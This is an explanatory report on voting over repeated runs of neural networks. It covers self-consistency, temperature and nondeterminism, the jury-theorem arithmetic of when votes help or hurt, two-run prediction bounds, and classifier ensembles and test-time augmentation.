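# Combining several runs of a neural network: when voting beats a single run

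## What does it mean to combine several runs of a network?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process has tuned on examples. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a question, and computes an output, such as a label, a sentence or a worked solution. In many networks part of that computation involves chance, so the same input can produce different answers on different runs. Combining runs means running the network several times on one input and applying a rule to get a single answer from the results. The usual rule is to take the most common answer.

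In this report, a run is one complete pass of a network on an input, ending in one answer. Papers also use the terms "sample", "trace", "path" and "call". An ensemble, by contrast, combines the outputs of separately trained networks. The arithmetic of voting applies both to combining runs and to ensembles, which is why their histories overlap.

That history starts in 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about juries. If jurors decide a yes-or-no question independently, each with the same probability above one half of being right, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the jury grows (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, showed that ensembles of similar networks reduce the error that remains after one network has been carefully tuned. Wang, Wei and colleagues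 (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled many chains of reasoning from a single language model and kept the most common final answer, a method they named self-consistency.

### Where the chance comes from

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network scores every token in its vocabulary, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. The program adds this token to the text, and the network uses the extended text to score the next token, so a different draw early on can lead to a quite different solution.

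Temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides the scores by the temperature before applying softmax. If three candidate tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The top token's probability rises to 87% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 51% at 2. At temperature 0 the program always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding. Users cannot always choose the temperature. According to the programming site Real Python, Anthropic's interface rejects any value except 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

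Runs at temperature 0 can differ, though in principle they should be identical, and Anthropic's *Glossary* warns users of this. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the differences to the way servers handle requests. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions matters. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. The number of other people using the service can therefore shift the scores very slightly, which can change the chosen token when two are almost tied.

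The company tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts were identical. However, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that making outputs repeatable slows one widely used serving program by about 34% on average.

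Voting gains little from this residual noise. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the noise has little effect where a token's probability is near 0 or 1, and the most effect between about 0.2 and 0.8. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports that it can still move measured accuracy by a few points, most of all for reasoning models, because an early difference can grow over their long chains of thought. But ten runs at temperature 0 will mostly be near-copies. So will ten runs at a higher temperature if the software gives each the same random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of draws.

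Voting acts on the differences between runs on individual questions, which can be considerable even when the overall scores are stable. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs in which OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 requirements. The success rate was close to 96% each time, yet the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten of the requirements.

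An ordinary image classifier makes no random draw, so it returns the same label for the same picture, apart from rounding effects. Getting different runs therefore requires adding variation. One way is dropout, a training technique that switches off a random subset of the network's units at each step. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on. They passed each input through the network many times, with a different random subset switched off each time, and averaged the results. Their main aim was to measure the network's uncertainty. The method doesn't change the trained weights.

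Test-time augmentation alters the input instead. The user runs several modified copies of an image through the same model and combines the predictions. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), on labelling images pixel by pixel, used six versions: the original, two mirror images and three rotations. The same six versions are used every time, so nothing is random; the predictions differ because the network responds differently to the same object at another angle. Using ten crops of an image takes ten times the compute, as *StableTTA* (2026) points out. However, *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) found that standard augmentation lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of model and medical image dataset.

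### From a run to an answer

A run of a language model begins with a prompt and ends when the model stops writing. The model usually writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. If the model works as an agent, the run also includes its actions, such as searches or commands. Two runs almost never match word for word, so a vote compares only the final answers, which a program has to extract from the text.

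Wang and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt so that their models would finish with "The answer is X". For arithmetic, their program took the first number after that phrase. If a run's reasoning was that nine eggs at $2 each bring in $18, the program recorded only the 18. Two runs that reached 18 by different reasoning therefore counted as two votes for 18.

Later procedures have more steps. The one in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) looks first for the last expression that the model put in a box, then for markers such as "final answer", then for printed values in code, then at the last line. If all of these fail, it records no valid answer. For multiple-choice questions, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes a procedure that tries five text patterns in turn, then uses a small language model to extract the answer letter.

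Extracting the final answer from a model's output often goes wrong. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end with "Final answer:" and the answer. On open-form mathematics, Llama-3 70B failed to produce a readable answer in that format more than 60% of the time, and strict text matching cut its measured accuracy by 30 points. Even when the answers are readable, a text comparison can treat "2.00" and "2$" as different when they should count as the same.

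They scored single answers, but the problem also affects votes, where it can change the winner. Suppose the correct answer is one half, and seven runs return "1/2" twice, "0.5" twice and "2/3" three times. Four of the seven are right, but a program that compares raw text will pick 2/3. Because voting depends on comparing answers, it suits numbers, letters and short phrases. Essays need some other test of whether two outputs agree.

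### Rules for combining answers

One invented question can illustrate all the rules. How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both? There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and 6 numbers are on both lists, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 12 = 41. A model that subtracts the overlap only once gets 47, and one that doesn't subtract it at all gets 53. Suppose ten runs come out as follows, and a separate network scores each run between 0 and 1.

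| Answer | Runs | Scores | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (correct) | 4 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 47 | 3 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 53 | 2 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 27 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A majority vote returns the most frequent answer, here 41. This is really a plurality, because 41 has only four votes of ten, but the literature uses the term "majority" and so do the following sections. Given answers a₁ to a_N, the vote returns the answer a that maximises Σ 1(aᵢ = a), where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if aᵢ equals a and 0 otherwise. An odd number of runs prevents ties when there are only two possible answers, but five runs over three answers can still split 2–2–1. The program then needs another rule, such as picking at random among the tied answers.

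With a classifier, averaging the probabilities that each run gives to every label uses more information than voting, and can produce a different result. If three runs give "cat" 55%, 55% and 10%, with the rest on "dog", the vote is 2–1 for cat, but the average is 40% cat and 60% dog. A language model solving a maths problem doesn't directly give a probability for each answer, because it can reach the same number through countless chains of reasoning. The share of runs that end in a particular answer, such as 41, estimates the model's total probability of giving that answer.

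In a confidence-weighted vote, each run counts in proportion to a score. The score may come from the model's own token probabilities, which Wang and colleagues tried, or from a verifier, a network trained to estimate whether a solution is correct. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the verifier-weighted version as an ordinary vote in which each run counts for its verifier score instead of 1. In the table, 41 still wins, by 2.4 to 2.0. If the three runs for 47 had scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, 47 would have won with 2.5.

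Another method is to pick a single run. A verifier, or a reward model (a network trained to rate outputs), scores every run, and the program returns the one with the highest score, regardless of how many runs agree. With the scores in the table, this selects 47, because one wrong run got 0.9. How well the method works depends on whether high scores go with correct answers. More runs widen the search if the verifier is strong, but with a weak verifier, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, they add chances to pick something confidently wrong. Fadeeva and colleagues also use a verifier to steer each run while the model is still writing it, because choosing among finished runs cannot help much if the model rarely produces a correct one.

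### Three measures of accuracy

Single-run accuracy is the expected share of questions that one run answers correctly. Vote accuracy at N is the expected share of questions for which the most frequent answer among N runs is correct. Answer availability is the share of questions for which the correct answer appears at least once among the N runs, whether or not any method selects it.

For a single question, these shares become probabilities, and ten runs give only a rough estimate of them. Suppose the model's true probabilities for the four answers to the counting question are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The last column comes from adding up the probabilities of every way ten votes can fall, with ties broken at random.

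| Measure | Names in papers | In the ten runs above | Expected for ten fresh runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-run accuracy | pass@1 | 4 of 10 | 0.40 |
| Vote accuracy at 10 | maj@10, cons@10 | correct | 0.57 |
| Answer availability | pass@10 | present | 1 − 0.6¹⁰ = 0.994 |

Voting improves on a single run by 17 points but is still wrong more than 40% of the time, even though at least one run almost always produces the right answer. A perfect verifier would correct nearly all of these errors.

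Definitions differ between papers, sometimes greatly. For coding tasks, where two correct programs may look nothing alike, *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) runs each program against tests and counts the task as solved only if most runs pass. Under that rule the ten runs above would score zero, since six failed. If each run has a 40% chance of passing, six or more would pass in only about 17% of batches of ten.

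### What a vote can repair

Voting usually removes errors that vary between runs, such as an arithmetic slip that happens in one run and not in the next. In the table, the six wrong runs are split among three answers, none of which gets enough votes to beat 41.

Voting cannot remove an error that the model makes nearly every time. Suppose the model overlooks the phrase "but not by both" and answers 47 in 90% of runs, and gives the correct answer, 41, in the other 10%. A single run then has a one-in-ten chance of being right, while a vote over ten runs has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance. As the number of runs grows, the vote converges on the modal answer, the one the model gives most often to that question, whether or not it is correct.

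Condorcet's theorem excludes this case by assuming independent errors. Jurors who have all heard the same misleading witness violate that assumption even if they never speak to one another. Runs of one network have far more in common, since they share weights, training data and usually the prompt. For agents, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) measured gains of only 0 to 2 points from majority voting. It attributes the small gains to early wrong actions that the agent repeats from run to run, reaching the same wrong answer each time.

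## Why can a vote be more accurate than a single run?

Whether a vote helps on a question depends on how often the model answers that question correctly, called the per-question success rate, p. If a model answers a question correctly in 70 of every 100 runs, p is 0.7.

### Yes/no questions

When there are only two possible answers, every wrong run gives the same wrong answer, so the vote is correct if more than half of the runs are. With three runs at p = 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. The first two are right and the third wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. The wrong run could also be the first or the second, so exactly two runs are right with probability 3 × 0.147 = 0.441. The vote is correct with probability 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, compared with 0.7 for a single run.

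The same counting works for any odd number of runs N:

P_N(p) = Σ C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N−k), adding up k from (N + 1)/2 to N

Here k is the number of correct runs, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N runs are correct. With five runs at p = 0.7, the terms for three, four and five correct runs are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which sum to 0.837.

| Success rate | 3 runs | 5 runs | 11 runs | 21 runs |
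|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.991 | >0.999 | >0.999 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.922 | 0.974 |
| 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.593 | 0.633 | 0.679 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.247 | 0.174 |

If a single run is correct more than half the time, adding runs brings the vote's accuracy closer to 100%, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. If a single run is correct less than half the time, adding runs makes the vote steadily less accurate. At exactly one half, the vote's accuracy stays at 0.5 however many runs there are.

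The formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the runs are independent. Independence is a reasonable assumption for a fixed question, because each run makes its own random draws. Once p is known, learning that one run was right doesn't change the odds for the next. All the runs share the same weights and training data, but p already includes the effect of these, and it may be 0.99 on one question and 0.1 on another.

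Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, shows where the gain comes from. Adding two runs can change the result only if the existing vote is as close as possible. Suppose three runs at p = 0.7 have produced one right answer and two wrong ones, which happens with probability 0.189. Two more correct runs, with probability 0.49, would overturn the result. That rescues the vote in 9.3% of cases. In the opposite case, two right and one wrong (probability 0.441), two more wrong runs (probability 0.09) would spoil a correct vote, which happens in 4.0% of cases. The difference is 5.3 points, exactly the step from 0.784 to 0.837. In general:

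P_{N+2}(p) − P_N(p) = C(N, (N+1)/2) × [p(1 − p)]^((N+1)/2) × (2p − 1)

Adding runs raises accuracy when the success rate is above one half and lowers it when the rate is below, because the last factor changes sign at one half. The middle factor determines how quickly these changes shrink as runs are added, and it shrinks fastest when the success rate is far from one half. For the step from one run to three, the formula reduces to p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which has a maximum of 0.096 at a success rate of about 0.79. A three-run vote on yes/no questions can therefore add at most about 10 percentage points.

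Adding a fourth run to a three-run vote doesn't make it more accurate if ties are broken at random. Discarding one of four runs at random keeps the winner of a 3–1 vote and turns a 2–2 tie into a 2–1 win for either answer with equal chance, just as a coin toss would.

Runs often disagree even when their majority vote is reliable. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated that a majority of 20 runs at p = 0.9 is correct more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two runs dissent in about 61% of cases. The margin is more informative than whether any runs dissent. At p = 0.7, an 8–6 vote is right with probability 0.845. Two runs that agree are exactly as reliable, because the six minority votes cancel six of the majority's votes and leave a lead of two.

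### Questions with many possible answers

On an open question, where wrong runs can split among several answers, the correct answer only needs more votes than any single rival.

List and Goodin (2001) proved in *Epistemic Democracy* that if every voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any other single option, the correct option is the most likely winner, and its chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. The same proof applies to runs. Suppose a model gives the correct answer in 30% of runs and each of seven wrong answers in 10%. A vote with ties broken at random is then correct with probability 0.34 for three runs, 0.43 for five and more than 0.99 for 101.

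Now suppose that the correct answer still comes up in 30% of runs, but one wrong answer comes up in 40% and three others in 10% each. As the number of runs grows, the vote settles on the 40% answer. Small votes are still slightly more accurate than a single run, at 31% for three runs and 33% for five, because they tend to eliminate the three rare answers. With 101 runs, the vote is correct only about 11% of the time. A small trial can therefore show a gain on a question that a large vote will usually get wrong.

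Liu gives the smallest case in which the distribution of errors matters. A single run is correct with probability p = 0.4, however the errors are distributed. If all the errors are the same wrong answer, a vote of three is correct with probability 0.352, as in the table above. If the errors are split equally between two wrong answers, each given by 30% of runs, the vote is correct with probability 0.424. The extra 0.072 comes from three-way ties, of which the correct answer wins a third. With unlimited runs, the vote is certain to be wrong in the first case and right in the second.

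How quickly accuracy improves with more voters depends on the correct option's lead over its strongest rival. List and Goodin calculated how often the correct option wins outright, counting ties as failures. With 101 voters, it wins 58% of the time if each voter has a 51% chance of choosing it and a 49% chance of choosing its only rival. It wins 98.7% of the time if those chances are 50% for the correct option and 30% and 20% for two rivals, even though each voter is slightly less likely to be right.

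### Unlimited runs

As the number of runs grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer, so an unlimited vote returns the model's most probable answer. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) uses this limit as a target for voting. In one of its examples, a model answers 42 with probability 70% and 105 with probability 30%, so an unlimited vote always returns 42. In another, the probabilities are 40% for 111, 25% for 1, 20% for 2 and 15% for 702, so the vote always returns 111.

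As the number of runs grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer to each question, so its accuracy approaches the share of questions where that answer is correct. If the most common answer is correct on 27 of 30 problems, the vote's accuracy approaches 90%, whether single runs get those 27 right 95% or 45% of the time on average. For yes/no questions, the limit is the share of questions that single runs get right more than half the time, plus half the share they get right exactly half the time.

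Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, separate the part that more runs can improve from the part that they can't. They treat an answer's share of the votes as an estimate of the probability that it is correct, and measure its squared error. For a correct answer that the model gives with probability p, the expected error after N runs is

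p(1 − p)/N + (1 − p)²

The first term is sampling error. At p = 0.4 it is 0.24 for one run and 0.024 for ten. The second term is the model's own error, which is 0.36 here and does not change with the number of runs. The sum measures how well the vote share works as a confidence score, not whether the correct answer wins the vote. A correct answer that appears in 40% of runs is almost certain to win a large enough vote if every other answer is below 40%, even though the second term remains large.

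### Why average accuracy doesn't settle it

Benchmarks usually report single-run accuracy averaged over many questions. Sasahara and colleagues point out that this average is not the success rate on each question, which the formula for a vote's accuracy requires.

Two models can both score 70% on yes/no questions but benefit differently from voting. The first has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly on any run. Voting raises its accuracy to 78.4% with three runs and 83.7% with five, and its accuracy approaches 100% as more runs are added. The second always answers the same 70% of the questions correctly and the other 30% incorrectly, so voting leaves its score at 70%.

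Real models fall between these extremes, and some mixtures give surprising results. Liu constructed five sets of yes/no questions on which a single run is correct exactly 75% of the time. The accuracies below come from applying the voting formula to each group of questions and averaging the results.

| Make-up of the question set | 3 runs | 5 runs | 21 runs | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% always right, 25% always wrong | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
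| 67% always right, 33% at 0.25 | 71.9% | 70.1% | 66.9% | 66.7% |
| 58% always right, 21% at 0.6, 21% at 0.2 | 74.0% | 73.8% | 75.6% | 79.2% |
| 70% at 0.9, 30% at 0.4 | 78.6% | 78.9% | 75.2% | 70.0% |
| 49% always right, 51% at 0.51 | 75.3% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 100% |

The fourth row rises and then falls because accuracy on the two groups changes at different speeds. Going from one run to three adds 7.2 points on the questions at 0.9 and loses 4.8 on those at 0.4. Going from five to seven adds only 0.6 points on the first group, which is already close to perfect, but still loses 2.8 on the second. The third row falls and then rises because accuracy on the questions at 0.2 quickly drops close to zero, while accuracy on those at 0.6 keeps improving slowly. In the last row, a vote with enough runs would get everything right, but 21 runs achieve almost none of that gain. These populations were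 invented to show what is possible, but measured curves can also turn downward.

The same problem arises with juries. Given the evidence they share, jurors make mistakes independently, as runs do, but if that evidence is misleading, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between the jury theorem's two premises, independence and competence, which are rarely both plausible for the same description of the case.

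We can instead assume only that success rates above one half are at least as common as their mirror images below it, so that 0.7 is at least as common as 0.3, 0.6 as 0.4, and so on. According to a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accuracy then never falls as voters are added, but its limit is below 100% unless every case has a success rate above one half. The fourth row of the table does not meet this assumption, because 30% of its questions have a success rate of 0.4 and none have 0.6.

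### Predicting the gain from two runs

Measuring the model's success rate on each question would take many runs. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows how much can be learned from two runs per question. The test needs a validation set, a sample of questions with known answers. The user runs the model twice on each question and counts how often both runs are right, exactly one is right, and neither is right.

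The test rests on four assumptions:

- The task is a yes/no decision, so a vote is correct exactly when most of its runs are.
- The validation questions are a random sample of the questions the model will face.
- Each question has a fixed success rate, and the two runs are independent given that rate.
- The model, prompt and settings stay the same when voting begins.

Software that reuses earlier outputs would break the third assumption. Liu did this deliberately on 128 problems by copying each fresh output three times. The first two runs then always agreed, so the test predicted that voting would not change accuracy. The measured accuracy of larger votes differed from that prediction by up to 0.78 points.

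The counts give two averages, which statisticians call moments. The first, μ, is the average success rate, which equals single-run accuracy. The second, ν, is the average squared success rate. It equals the share of questions that both runs get right, because two independent runs are both right with probability p² on a question with success rate p. The two 70% models above have the same μ but different ν. Both runs are right on 49% of questions if the success rate is 0.7 on every question, and on 70% if the model is always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest.

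A vote of three on one question is correct with probability 3p² − 2p³. Its average over all questions therefore needs the average of p³, which two runs don't reveal. The two known moments limit what that third average can be, and Liu derives the lowest and highest possible three-vote accuracy:

lowest = ν + 2(μ − ν)²/(1 − μ)

highest = 3ν − 2ν²/μ

These are the tightest possible bounds, since for each there is a set of success rates that fits the data and reaches it exactly.

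In a vote among three runs, the third run decides the result only when the first two disagree. Let B be the share of questions that the first two runs both get right, and S the share that only one of them gets right. Single-run accuracy is B + S/2. The accuracy of the vote is B + S × r, where r is the chance that the third run is right on a question that only one of the first two got right. Voting therefore helps if r is above one half.

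Two runs per question don't measure r directly, but they give a lower and an upper bound. In the worst case, the model always gets some questions right and has the same, lower success rate r on all the others. Pairs with exactly one correct run (S) and pairs with none (W) then come only from the harder questions, where the first kind is 2r(1 − r)/(1 − r)² times as common as the second. This gives r = S/(S + 2W), which is above one half exactly when S is greater than 2W. Liu's rule follows: three votes are guaranteed to beat one run when pairs with exactly one correct run are more than twice as common as pairs with none. In the best case, the model always gets some questions wrong and has the same, higher success rate on all the others. The same reasoning then gives r = 2B/(2B + S), where B counts pairs with two correct runs.

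Here are two invented validation sets of 100 questions:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs right | 66 | 76 |
| Exactly one right | 26 | 6 |
| Neither right | 8 | 18 |
| Single-run accuracy | 79% | 79% |
| Range for r | 62% to 84% | 14% to 96% |
| Three-vote accuracy | 82.1% to 87.7% | 76.9% to 81.8% |

In set A, the 26 split pairs exceed twice the 8 double failures, so voting must help, by at least 3.1 points. Set B has only 6 split pairs, fewer than the 36 needed to guarantee a gain, so voting might gain up to 2.8 points or lose up to 2.1. Any change is small because the third run matters only on the six questions where the first two split. In general, voting over three runs can change accuracy by at most half the share of split pairs.

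These bounds treat the counts as the true proportions, which is optimistic with only 100 questions. In set A, the number of splits minus twice the number of double failures is 10, with a standard error of about 7.5, so chance could easily explain the surplus. Liu's method widens the bounds to allow for sampling error, and the paper's main experiments use thousands of questions.

Telling whether voting helps requires an answer key. Without one, a user can still measure how often runs disagree, which *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) defines for yes/no prompts as the chance that a run differs from the model's more common answer. But if a model had set A's counts reversed, with 8 both right and 66 both wrong, its runs would disagree just as often, and voting would make it less accurate.

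### What the test found on real models

Liu tested the method on three small open models and two yes/no tasks. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and in QQP, it judges whether two questions are duplicates. Each model answered 8,192 examples per task five times at each of three temperatures. The table shows QNLI at the lowest and highest temperatures. The correlation column measures how strongly one run's correctness predicts another's. It is 0 if every question has the same success rate and 100% if the model's answers to each question are always right or always wrong.

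| Model | Temperature | Single-run accuracy | Correlation | Gain from 5 votes, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.2 | 80.7% | 88% | +0.08 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.0 | 75.5% | 42% | +2.47 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.2 | 83.0% | 87% | +0.08 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2.0 | 80.2% | 52% | +1.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 | 84.2% | 98% | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 | 83.9% | 87% | +0.14 |

Qwen had the highest single-run accuracy on both tasks and gained almost nothing from voting. At temperature 0.2, its first two QNLI runs were both right on 6,869 examples, both wrong on 1,272, and split on 51. From these counts Liu calculated, at 95% confidence and allowing for all 18 settings tested, that three or five votes would add less than half a point.

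The ranking of models can change with the number of runs. On the same QNLI examples, Phi at temperature 2.0 was 0.86 points behind Llama at temperature 0.2 with a single run, but it led by 0.37 points after three votes and by 1.04 after five. Anyone who plans to use five runs should therefore compare models at five runs.

However, a large gain from voting is not a reason to raise the temperature, because the extra randomness can lower accuracy by more than voting raises it. Llama at temperature 2.0 reaches only about 78% on QNLI after five votes, compared with 80.7% from one run at 0.2. Phi also stays below its own low-temperature result, as does Llama on QQP.

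Liu also tested whether the two-run rule could show in advance that voting would help, using settings chosen on separate data. Liu ran Llama on longer QQP pairs and Phi on QNLI examples, with Phi's prompt wording drawn at random for each run. Both models ran at temperature 2.0 on 6,144 examples each. Llama had 2,310 split pairs and 966 double failures, and Phi had 1,770 and 709, so both satisfied the rule. After allowing for sampling error, the guaranteed gains were 0.70 points for Llama and 0.72 for Phi. With a third run on 1,024 of the examples, the measured gains were 3.22 and 4.65 points.

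The guarantee applies only to the setting being tested. On those 1,024 examples, Phi scored 81.15% after three votes with varied wording, but 84.28% in one run with the plain prompt.

Voting can still help when the rule isn't met. Liu ran Qwen3-14B nine times on 496 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The first two runs were both right on 441 problems, split on 23 and both wrong on 32. A guarantee would require 64 splits, so the bounds left open whether voting would help or hurt. The share of problems with a correct majority rose from 91.89% with one run to 92.74% with nine.

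Because these answers are numbers, wrong runs can disagree with one another. Choosing the most frequent answer, with ties broken at random, raised accuracy further, to 93.25%. For such tasks, Liu's lower bound still holds because an answer with more than half the votes always wins, but the upper bound does not, because the correct answer can win without a majority.

### Extrapolating to more runs

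The same two moments also give bounds for larger votes. Votes of five or more runs have no equally short formula, but Liu proves that the best and worst cases need at most three different success rates, so a computer can find them quickly. To predict a single accuracy rather than a range, Liu fits a standard model from educational testing, in which questions vary smoothly in difficulty. Across the 18 settings on QNLI and QQP, the model's predictions for votes of three and five runs were off by about 0.2 points on average.

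Predictions for unlimited votes are much less certain. In set A, three votes must score between 82.1% and 87.7%, but Liu's formula for unlimited votes gives a range of about 70% to 100%. In set B the range is 73% to 85%. So in set A, where three votes are sure to help, unlimited votes could still score nine points below a single run.

The low end of that range is plausible. Suppose 30% of questions have a success rate just below one half and the other 70% have a rate of about 0.91. On average, two runs would both be right on 66 questions, disagree on 26 and both be wrong on 8, the same as set A. A vote of three runs would score about 84%, because accuracy improves a lot on the easier questions and barely changes on the harder ones. A vote of unlimited runs would get all the harder questions wrong and score 70%. If the success rate on the harder questions were just above one half instead,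 the two-run counts would be nearly the same, but a vote of unlimited runs would score 100%.

Adding questions to the validation set doesn't remove this uncertainty. In the paper on the shape of voting curves, Liu proves that J runs per question are enough to determine the accuracy of votes of up to J runs, given enough questions. For larger votes, there are always some sets of success rates that produce identical validation results but different accuracies, and no fixed number of runs per question is guaranteed to reveal the limit that accuracy approaches as votes grow.

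## Does combining help classifiers, and does it protect against noisy or shifted inputs?

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photo. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained classifiers usually raises accuracy by a few percentage points at most. The predicted probabilities improve more, matching the real error rate more closely, especially on unusual inputs. Ways of getting several predictions with less computation tend to give smaller gains, and one of them can make results much worse.

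### Four ways to get several predictions

Of the ways to get several predictions to combine, training several networks takes the most computation. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) described the method now called a deep ensemble. They trained networks of one design on the same data, started each from different random weights, shuffled the examples differently for each, and averaged their probabilities. They also tried bagging, an older technique that trains each network on its own random resample of the data, but it made the results worse. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the original examples, so each network has less to learn from.

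Their largest test used ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The last column of the table gives the share of errors removed, which is the gain divided by the error of a single network. This helps compare strong and weak models, because a one-point gain removes a larger share of a strong model's errors.

| Networks averaged | Error | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | – |
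| 2 | 20.5% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 19.7% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 13.8% |
| 10 | 18.7% | 15.7% |

The second network alone provided almost half of the gain from ten.

Gal and Ghahramani's method, dropout at test time, needs only one trained network, but it still needs one pass for each prediction it combines. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared it with ensembles on pictures of handwritten digits and house numbers, using equal numbers of passes. The ensembles were more accurate and gave better probabilities. Separate training runs can arrive at quite different solutions, whereas dropout passes are all variations on one trained network.

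Test-time augmentation also uses one network, but runs it on altered copies of the input. On photographs it often adds no more than 2 points of accuracy, according to *StableTTA*. In tests on medical images in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, using 50 altered copies per image lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image network, from 87.0% to 55.4% on slides of bowel tissue and from 95.7% to 85.7% on blood cells. The study's only gain was on skin lesions, from 74.2% to 75.8%.

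These losses came from altering the images, not from averaging. Replacing the original image with a single altered copy led to a loss of up to 43 points, and averaging over more copies recovered only part of that. The networks had trained on unaltered images just 28 pixels wide, so even a slight rotation changed a large fraction of the pixels. The paper mainly attributes the losses to batch normalization, a step that rescales a network's internal signals using statistics from training, because altered images no longer fit those statistics. That can't be the whole explanation, since two simpler models without this step also lost about 8 and 9 points on blood cells. Changing only brightness, contrast and sharpness did less harm, but ResNet-18 still reached only 90.1% on blood cells. Anyone using augmentation should therefore test it first on images with known labels.

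A fourth way is to add random noise to the input many times and take a vote over the network's answers to the noisy copies. Engineers use this to stop attackers from changing the answer with tiny edits, though it lowers accuracy.

### Disagreement compared with error

Training extra networks is expensive, so it would help to know beforehand whether they will be worth it. The answer depends on how often the networks disagree compared with how often they are wrong. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, proved this for majority votes. They use two quantities:

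ensemble improvement rate = (average error of one network − error of the vote) / average error of one network

disagreement-error ratio = share of inputs on which two random networks disagree / average error of one network

The improvement rate is the share of errors removed. The disagreement-error ratio lies between 0 and 2, because at least one of two networks that disagree must be wrong.

Disagreement alone doesn't guarantee a gain. Suppose that 49 of 100 networks are always right and the other 51 all fail on the same 20% of images. The average error is 10.2%, but the vote fails on 20%, nearly twice as many. Theisen and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition they call competence. Let W be the share of networks that get a particular input wrong. An ensemble is competent if, for every t from 0 to ½,

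P(t ≤ W < ½) ≥ P(½ ≤ W ≤ 1 − t)

If t = 0.4, inputs on which 40% to 50% of the networks fail must be at least as common as inputs on which 50% to 60% fail. The example violates this, since 51% of the networks fail on a fifth of the images and there are no images on which 40% to 50% fail. Competence is similar to the mirror-image condition from jury theory, but it compares whole ranges on either side of one half instead of comparing each success rate p with 1 − p.

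A vote of a competent ensemble is never less accurate than its average member. Theisen and colleagues also proved limits on the improvement rate (EIR) in terms of the disagreement-error ratio (DER), where K is the number of classes:

DER ≥ EIR ≥ [2(K − 1)/K] × DER − (3K − 4)/K

The upper limit holds because a vote can correct a network only on inputs where the vote and the network disagree. The vote returns the most common answer, so a randomly chosen network disagrees with the vote no more often than it disagrees with another randomly chosen network.

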